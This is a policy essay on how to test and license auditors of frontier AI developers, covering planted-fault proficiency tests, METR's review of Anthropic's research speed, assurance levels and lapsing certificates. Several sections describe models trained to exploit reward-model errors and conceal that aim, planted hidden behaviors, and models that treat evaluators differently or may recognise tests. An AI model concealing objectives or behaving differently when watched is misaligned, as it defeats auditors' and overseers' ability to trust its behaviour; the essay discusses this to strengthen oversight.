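*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models make mistakes, such as giving higher scores to answers with some irrelevant feature. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting their mistakes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then had three days to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data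 discovered the aim, but the team that could only exchange messages with the model did not.

The game showed that auditors can find a concealed aim, but it is weak evidence of any one team's skill. The fourth team may have failed because of its limited access. In a proficiency test, every auditor should have the same access, matching what a real audit would provide. There were also very few trials. If each of the three successful teams had only a 50% chance of success, all three would still have succeeded one time in eight. The same people cannot play again because they now know the answer.

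### Planted faults and automated auditors

AuditBench addresses the problem of small samples by using 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or secretly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught models each behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained them not to confess using one of two methods. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 combinations.

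Their automated auditor, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The most useful added tool wrote many varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, lowered the rate to 22.3%. The models began to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on them.

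A list of tools in a license application is therefore poor evidence of an auditor's skill. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent a simpler version of the plain-text tool, the agent didn't use it at all in two-thirds of its attempts. A human team may also neglect good tools or misunderstand their results, so an examiner has to test the people and their tools together.

An automated auditor could also help the examiner keep the difficulty steady. If an agent found 40% of last year's faults and 70% of this year's, the new test is probably easier. The examiner would have to use the same version of the agent both years, since a newer one might find more faults even if the test were no easier. The newest agents are a useful minimum standard, because a human team that finds no more faults than an inexpensive agent adds little to an audit.

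It is much less certain that success with planted faults predicts success with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they taught each behavior through narrow training, which tends to change a small, recognizable part of a model. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. Many of their models also confessed readily until they received further training. Difficulty depended heavily on how the model was trained. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type most closely resembles a future frontier model. Failing such a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it, because an auditor who misses obvious planted faults will probably miss subtle natural ones, but an auditor who finds the planted faults may still miss the natural ones.

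Other planted faults are too faint. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior in response to more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If a similar share of the faults in a 20-fault test were too faint to find, a perfect auditor would score about 11. The examiner therefore has to confirm that each fault is present before using it to score auditors.

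An audit covers more than the model, so an examiner could also plant faults in a mock company's files, such as a signed safety test that engineers had run on an earlier version of the model. These cases would be cheaper to make than models with planted faults, and would test the skills that management-system auditors claim to have.

### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a test contains 20 independent faults and the pass mark is 16. If an auditor finds each fault with probability *p*, the chance of finding exactly *k* of them is C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* faults from 20. Adding the results for 16 through 20 gives the chance of passing. A shorter test could use the same 80% pass mark with only five faults:

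| Test | Passes if the auditor finds 90% of faults | Passes if the auditor finds 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faults, pass mark 16 | 96% | 5% |
| 5 faults, pass mark 4 | 92% | 34% |

The shorter test is almost as fair to the good auditor but passes about a third of the weak ones. A weak auditor has a 25.9% chance of finding exactly four of the five faults (5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4) and a 7.8% chance of finding all five (0.6⁵).

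Retakes widen the gap between the two tests. With three attempts, each using new faults, the weak auditor would pass the five-fault test at least once about 71% of the time, compared with about 15% for the longer test. Requiring auditors to pass three separate five-fault rounds would reduce the weak auditor's chance of passing to 4%, but the good auditor would fail almost a quarter of the time.

These figures assume that finding one fault does not affect the chance of finding another. But an auditor with one good technique may find every fault of one type and none of another. In an extreme case, the 20 faults might form four groups of five, with the auditor finding all or none of each group. To reach 16, the auditor would have to find all four groups. The good auditor's chance of passing would fall from 96% to 66% (0.9⁴), and the weak auditor's would rise from 5% to 13% (0.6⁴). Twenty faults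 made in the same way may therefore provide little more information than a few varied ones.

Time also limits the test. If each fault took three days, as in the game that Marks and colleagues organized, 20 faults would occupy a team for 60 days. The examiner could use smaller cases or put several faults in one model, although faults in the same model might interfere with each other. A reasonable compromise would be a short entry test followed by a few new cases every year, with the licensing body judging the accumulated results.

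### Counting false alarms

An auditor could pass any of these tests by reporting every imaginable fault. AuditBench allowed its agent ten guesses per model and counted an attempt as successful if any guess was right. This scoring is reasonable for comparing tools, but a developer that received nine false reports for every true one would soon ignore the auditor's reports.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measured both missed attacks and false alarms. Its AI agents had to decide whether someone had given a model further training for harmful purposes, and they could inspect the training data and question the model. A single agent detected 5.6% of the attacks when the alarm threshold was high enough to avoid all false alarms, and 40.4% when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless models. Combining several audits of each model raised detection to 49.4%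 without any false alarms.

The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models have been tampered with. If its rates held, the single agent would detect about eight of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

A proficiency test should therefore include models without planted faults. If it includes 20 and allows at most two false alarms, an auditor who wrongly reports faults in 5% of clean models would pass this part about 92% of the time, and one who does so in 30% would pass about 4% of the time. If missed faults and false alarms are independent, an auditor who finds 90% of faults and has a 5% false-alarm rate would pass both parts about 88% of the time.

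But a model without a planted fault may still have a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the existing quirks of the models they started with, so an auditor could report a real problem the examiner did not know about. The examiner needs to investigate unexpected findings before counting them as false alarms, or the test will penalize candidates for finding real faults.

### Replacing faults that leak

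Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and training data, so AuditBench is good for practice but useless as a secret examination. Even private tests can leak, because auditors change employers and talk to colleagues. Suppose a weak auditor who normally finds 60% of faults learns ten of the 20 answers in advance. To reach the pass mark of 16, the auditor now needs to find only six of the other ten faults, which raises the chance of passing from 5% to 63%.

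New faults are expensive to make. For each behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 6,000 training conversations for one method and 40,000 documents for the other, then trained the models not to confess. AI did much of the writing, but specialists still have to design each fault and check that it works. If a new fault costs $20,000 (an invented figure) and only seven in 13 are usable, the examiner must make about 37 to get 20, which would cost $740,000. Each auditing organization would owe about $15,000 if 50 shared the cost, but $74,000 if only ten did, which a small research group might not be able to pay.

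Public or charitable money could cover part of the cost. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of the quality of audits and auditors, and a proficiency test would be one way to do this. If developers contribute, they should have no say in choosing the faults, since they might prefer ones their own models do not have.

The examiner can also keep each fault usable for longer by testing all candidates in the same week and drawing each test at random from a larger private collection. Mixing old faults with new ones would save money and help reveal leaks. An auditor who finds all ten old faults but only five of the ten new ones has probably seen some of the answers.

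## Auditing a developer against current capabilities

Unlike a test with planted faults, an audit of a real developer has no answer key, and the developer controls most of the evidence. An auditor typically agrees on the scope and criteria, obtains access, and gathers evidence from models, documents and staff. The auditor then tests the developer's claims, lets the developer correct factual errors, and issues a conclusion that states its limits.

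The fullest public example so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had no license, and no law required Anthropic to give it access, but the work included most of the steps of an audit.

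### Agreeing on scope and criteria

Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit can cover less. METR's audit covered one danger within this range, which is that capabilities could grow faster than anyone can prepare safeguards if AI models do much of the work of building their successors.

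Anthropic had already written a criterion for this danger into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the criterion has two conditions. Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the increase, rather than faster growth in computing power or other resources.

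Even this fairly precise criterion requires judgment about the baseline. METR compared current progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose Anthropic's fastest sustained stretch before AI made much difference was 1.2 times the average for that period (an invented figure). Progress at 1.9 times the average would then be only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate (1.9 ÷ 1.2), well below the threshold. An auditor and a developer should therefore agree on the baseline before either sees the results.

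They also need to agree on who can change the scope. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge. A developer with the same freedom could remove any check likely to embarrass it, so a licensed auditor should at least have to report every such change, as METR did.

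Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She would have outside experts investigate open questions and publish their evidence, as scientists do. It may therefore be premature to license auditors to check compliance for this kind of risk. For better-understood risks, such as model theft, auditors can already compare a developer's practice with known precautions.

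### Obtaining access

The least intrusive way to examine a model is black-box access, in which the auditor sends it questions and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that this leaves too much hidden. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or pieces of text, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts only ten tokens long, so an auditor can try almost none of them. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal calculations, use them to search for harmful prompts more efficiently, and train the model further to find out what it has learned to conceal. The paper also calls for outside-the-box access, meaning information about the training data, the methods and the developer's own test results. In the auditing game described earlier, the only team limited to conversation was also the only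 one that failed, which fits the paper's argument.

METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For a study of research speed, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on past models and staffing figures, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models.

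These differences are partly reasonable. An auditor can learn more about the speed of progress from years of records than from a week with one model, and needs the model itself to judge whether it would sabotage its developer. But a reader who sees only that METR "reviewed" Anthropic cannot tell which kind of access METR had. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, which raises separate questions about independence.

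Access also makes the auditor a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. To protect confidential information, METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity, and researchers working on unreleased models refer to them by code names (METR, 2026). A small auditor may find such precautions expensive, but a developer has good reason to refuse access without them.

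### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit can support:

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company supplies | Mainly a particular system, with some non-public information | Whether claims about that system hold up |
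| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Whether the company's wider practices are sound |
| AAL-3 | Less again | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, though skillful deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | The same range, in enough depth to expose deception | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor |

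They regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI generally. Companies closest to the state of the art should aim for AAL-2 soon.

Suppose a developer submits a model and says it has nothing stronger. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the model and report the claim that nothing stronger exists as the company's statement. At AAL-2, the auditor could also search internal records for a stronger model and ask engineers which models they use every day. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that no stronger model existed anywhere, including on rented computers the developer had not mentioned.

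That last task is much of the reason the top two levels remain out of reach. To prove that a model doesn't exist, an auditor needs a complete and trustworthy account of how the company used its computing power, and companies are reluctant to show outsiders everything such an account would contain. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 neither technically nor organizationally feasible yet, and call for research and early trials to make them so. They suggest, for example, having AI systems analyze or summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly. METR's study of research speed looks closest to AAL-2. It drew on far more than public information, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR could not rule out that something important was missing.

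### Establishing the state of the art

An auditor who must judge whether safeguards are "in line with the state of the art" first has to establish what the state of the art is. One way is to run its own tests, but these become less informative as models improve. If the leading models all solve at least 97 of 100 tasks, even a large improvement can add only three points. METR has noted that Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly have this problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with measuring the abilities that matter for AI research.

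Comparing a developer with others can show whether its results are unusual. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, and METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The comparison showed that the estimate was sensitive to which models were included, but not which figure was right.

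Unreleased models can also change how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models make that explanation hard to defend. METR recorded when each model became available to most employees, because a model may help with research for months before its public release, or without ever being released.

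Evidence of real threats shows what people and models do outside a test. When METR considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, it gave some weight to the absence of public reports that the model had done so in any important field. Such an absence is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used for months, but it is no evidence about a model that nobody outside the company has tried.

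Sometimes only the developer knows what has become possible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the jump in Mythos Preview's abilities. The company attributed the gains to human research, not to help from AI. It said its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, but that this was also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. An auditor must either accept such an explanation or examine the secret research, in which case the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

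Secrecy at one company can also weaken audits at another. If one developer privately finds a much better way to detect dangerous abilities, an auditor elsewhere may approve an inferior method as the best available. An auditor who has worked at both companies would know about the better method but could not disclose it. Cotra reports that developers learn about each other's safety work mainly through publications, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. A law could require developers to report important new tests and safeguards to the licensing body, which could then raise its expectations of auditors without revealing their source.

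### Gathering evidence from people and models

Interviews can reveal explanations that records leave out. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI had led them to try many more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the main reason for the speed-up. An auditor who had interviewed only the first researcher would not have heard the hiring explanation.

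Employees' estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff's average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave this little weight because staff who finish a day's work in an hour may still have to wait for computers, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

Models are also hard to audit by questioning, because their answers can depend on who seems to be asking. In the Transluce study mentioned earlier, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude models the same questions under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people at the same organizations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the general public. The researchers conveyed each identity through an email address and a short background note, much as an ordinary software account might.

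With well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just predicted, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5.0 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious, and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. With the linguist Emily Bender's name, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are not evidence about the people concerned and probably arose by accident during training.

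The pattern extends beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have exposed this. In the main experiment, the models there mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among the recent models in the 24-model comparison, mentioning the user in 63% of cases.

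An auditor working under a recognizable name could therefore measure how a model treats auditors rather than the public. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the tests under several identities, including ordinary ones, and report any difference, but this takes many requests. Judging by the random variation in the Transluce data, with 100 borderline requests under each of two names, the measured difference between the names would have a typical error of about 3.9 points, so even the 7.3-point effect could easily be mistaken for chance. With 400 requests under each name, the error would fall to about 2 points.

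The study gives less reason to doubt tests with clear right answers. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured what models said in response to fixed prompts, not how well they performed important tasks. In a small pilot, they found no such effect on some more objective questions. For the duty to prevent cyberattacks, measuring a model's ability to break into a network is probably less prone to this problem than measuring its tendency to refuse. A model might still hold back its abilities for certain users, but the study did not find that.

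### Testing the developer's claims

In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, which had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, but largely because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the report. It found Anthropic's case inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A pass-or-fail audit of the claim would have hidden this result. Auditors need a third option, which is to find that the developer has not established its claim, even when they believe the claim is true.

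A subtler problem with the August risk report was that Anthropic's public statement was firmer than its private one. It told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa reports, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

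The public statement was consistent with the 1.97 figure, which is less than two, and it matched Anthropic's central estimate. An auditor checking only for literal accuracy would have passed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public could not have discovered this disagreement, because the doubt appeared only in the private version.

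*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The benchmark estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that covered only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. It is also uncertain whether progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work.

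Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said it might soon cross it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The company and its outside reviewers had so come close to agreement within about three months of a report that put the speed-up below two. It isn't possible to tell how much METR's work contributed to that change, because Anthropic's own evidence was also growing.

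### Corrections, redactions and the conclusion

A developer should have a chance to point out mistakes before an auditor publishes. Brundage and colleagues want a structured process for this that does not let the company influence the conclusions. METR's review in May is a good model. METR published its original review alongside a version updated to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make to its own report, with an appendix on the differences.

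The powers to redact any part of a review and to veto its publication are more dangerous. Anthropic had both over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It used neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But a company with a veto can allow favorable reviews and suppress the rest, so its decision not to veto one review is little evidence of whether it has suppressed others.

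Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers accelerate. That concern is plausible, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger under study. But Anthropic decided what was too sensitive to publish, and it also had a commercial interest in that decision.

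METR had kept the right to say that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, but readers still had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged. They also had to rely on its candor, since criticizing redactions might, as METR noted, affect its future access to companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

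Expert reviewers with deep access can correct misleading impressions that outsiders could not detect, but outsiders then struggle to judge the reviewers. Cotra argues for publishing evidence partly because a lenient evaluator can issue conclusions as confident as a rigorous one's. A licensing law could reduce this problem by giving the oversight body the unredacted report and letting that body, not the developer, decide disputed redactions. Brundage and colleagues likewise want boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators to receive the full text. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to subpoena what Anthropic knows.

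The published conclusion should be no stronger than the evidence. When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found low rates of deception, but Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the tests. Including that qualification is more useful than reporting only that the model passed. An auditor assessing the duty to prevent cyberattacks might write that a named version of a model resisted misuse in 400 attempts under each of four user identities, that the audit reached AAL-1, that the developer withheld its training records, and that the conclusion lapses if the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

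## Keeping the standard and the certificates up to date

An audit conclusion that lapses when the developer changes its model is useful only if an auditor is ready to reach a new conclusion. The law, the audit criteria, the auditor's skill and the audit certificate go out of date at different speeds.

If an auditor had certified Kimi K3's protections against cyberattacks in July 2026, the certificate would not have covered K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released 99 days later. The audit criteria might have lasted longer, until the hacking tests they named became too easy or attackers discovered a method the criteria left out. The auditor's skills would have become outdated as newer models needed different instructions and tools to reach their full ability. A law that only required safeguards in line with the state of the art might have needed no change for years.

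Updating one of the four does not update the others. An auditor who passed a demanding proficiency test last week may still have to apply last year's criteria, and a new certificate may be based on a test that stopped being informative months ago.

### How far behind an audit result can fall

The longest possible delay is easy to calculate:

age of the oldest result in use = drafting time + time between revisions + time between audits.

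If an agency spends 12 months drafting a rule and replaces it every 36 months, the rule will be based on 48-month-old technology just before its replacement takes effect, because it reflects the technology as it was when drafting began. If AI capability on some measure doubles every six months, the leading models would have doubled eight times on that measure over those 48 months, a 256-fold improvement (2⁸).

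A body that writes audit criteria might take one month to draft them and replace them every three months. If it starts drafting on January 1, 2027, the criteria take effect on February 1 and remain in force until May 1, four months after drafting began. But a developer audited on April 30 may not be audited again until April 30, 2028. By then, its certificate reflects technology that is 16 months old, or about 2.7 doublings.

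Agencies also inspect companies at intervals, so a fair comparison adds the same 12 months to the rule. The table does this, and includes an agency that revises its rules much more often:

| Arrangement | Oldest criteria in use | Oldest result in use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule revised every 36 months after 12 months of drafting, yearly inspection | 48 months | 60 months | 10 |
| Rule revised every 6 months after 3 months of drafting, yearly inspection | 9 months | 21 months | 3.5 |
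| Criteria revised every 3 months after 1 month of drafting, yearly audit | 4 months | 16 months | 2.7 |
| The same criteria, quarterly audit | 4 months | 7 months | 1.2 |

Auditors are much quicker than the slow rule, but only five months quicker than the faster agency. Once the criteria are reasonably current, the interval between audits causes most of the delay. Revising the criteria every month instead of every three would save two months, while auditing quarterly instead of yearly would save nine.

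These are worst cases. The average result in use would be about 36 months old under the slow rule and 8.5 months old under certified auditors with yearly audits. The formula assumes that auditors apply new criteria immediately and well. But it can overstate their delay, because a good auditor working under a broad duty can respond to a new danger before anyone adds it to the criteria.

### What doubles, and how fast

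The time horizon is a widely used measure of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, which is typically several times longer than the agent takes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

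According to METR (2026), the leading models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the oldest result in use would be 8.6 doublings behind under the slow rule and 2.3 doublings behind with yearly audits.

Progress has probably become faster since then. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the roughly 6.4 hours the old trend would have predicted. In January 2026, Cotra expected the leading model's horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March already thought this forecast was much too cautious.

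The measurements have since become less useful. In May 2026, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. If that applied to time horizons, the doubling time would be about 3.5 months, and a 16-month-old result would be 4.6 doublings behind.

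Outside analysts have tested the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

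*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a stronger objection, comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so a regulator estimating when AI could replace a research team should probably give the internal data more weight. For hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attack worked, the benchmark may be the better guide.

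A different doubling time would change every figure in the table by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change which regime is faster, but it would affect how much delay a legislature can tolerate. A doubling in the length of software tasks also doesn't mean that danger has doubled, and one release can matter more than several doublings if it is the first to give attackers a useful ability.

### How fast real standards move

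The European Union has tried a division of labor close to the one certified auditors need. Its AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, and outside experts write the technical details as harmonized standards. Once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity described earlier.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The organizations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first harmonized standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and were still developing the others. At a doubling every seven months, 41 months is almost six doublings.

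On May 29, 2026, the EU's legislators adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postpones the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems and lists the missing standards as one reason. The rules for sensitive uses such as credit scoring will now apply from December 2, 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, describes this as a 16-month postponement that leaves the duties themselves unchanged. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act excessively demanding and argues that the amendment only bought the EU more time.

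This weakens the argument that outside experts can always update the details faster than lawmakers. The legislators amended a law less than two years after publishing it, while the standards organizations needed almost three and a half years to produce one standard. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards organizations, since changing a date is much easier than agreeing on a technical method, and CEN and CENELEC also had to cover many kinds of AI at once. A licensing body that revised only its cybersecurity criteria would have a smaller job.

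The first standard covers quality management, meaning how an AI company organizes and checks its work. Those practices change relatively slowly, so the long wait may not have made the standard much less useful. But a standard that named a specific hacking test in May 2023 would have been almost useless by October 2026.

Standards organizations could move faster by consulting fewer people, but outsiders would then have less chance to notice a rule that favors industry. Openness was already a concern. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on November 27 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

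For general-purpose models, the EU has relied on its 2025 Code of Practice instead. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonized standards for them. The AI Act tells the EU's AI Office to encourage revisions of such codes as appropriate, but does not set how often. A code can therefore change without waiting for CEN and CENELEC, but following it gives companies less legal protection than following a harmonized standard would, because it does not bring the presumption of conformity.

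International standards also have a long review cycle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) normally reviews each of its standards at least once every five years, so a routine review of ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, could come as late as 2030, although ISO can start one sooner. That cycle is tolerable for management systems, which change slowly, but it would not suit criteria for testing models.

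Commercial certification can be faster. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC announced a joint service that includes quarterly retesting under AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai calls the service promising but adds that better methods cannot make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

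Quarterly retesting would remove most of the delay in the earlier example if the tests were also updated. Unchanged tests will reveal that the product has changed but may miss a new kind of attack. AIUC-1 also addresses risks to businesses that use AI agents, a narrower task than deciding whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" to deal with changes between audits. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people can use the model. It would also define what counts as a material change. When one occurred, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor reviewed it. There is a precedent in aviation, where an organization must seek an amendment to its approval if its activities change so much that it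 no longer meets its requirements.

The time spent on reviews depends almost entirely on how a material change is defined. If a developer makes 50 changes a year and each triggers a one-week review, its certificate will be under review for 50 weeks. If only one change in ten is material, the reviews will take five weeks. Financial auditors have established ways to decide whether an error is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change to an AI system should require a new certificate.

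With a numerical trigger, the auditor should also compare each version with the last one that an auditor examined. Suppose a change counts as material if it raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than five points. If the auditor compared each version only with the one before it, a developer could release ten updates that each add four points, raising the score by 40 points without a review. The trigger should not depend on the developer's own description either, since Moonshot could have called K3.1 Pro a mere update to K3.

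Developers have a reason not to disclose changes that would suspend their certificates. Brundage and colleagues want them to warn auditors in advance, and point out that companies also benefit from finding out when an update has accidentally made a model worse. But that benefit may not outweigh the disadvantage of a delayed release. A law could make concealing a material change a separate violation, with a larger penalty than the change itself would have brought.

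Legislators also have to decide what happens after a certificate lapses. Stopping the service at once could hurt hospitals or companies that depend on it, while a long grace period would leave a possibly dangerous model in use. They could compromise by letting existing users continue for a few weeks but stopping the developer from adding users or capabilities. With an open-weight model, the lapse would mostly serve as a warning.

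### Changes outside the developer

A certificate can become wrong even if the developer changes nothing. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program released in early 2023. People had assumed that models producing only text could not carry out projects with many steps. AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to plan and pursue such projects, and no earlier internal audit had tested for this. A model that poses little biological risk today may also pose more after someone releases better tools for designing biological molecules.

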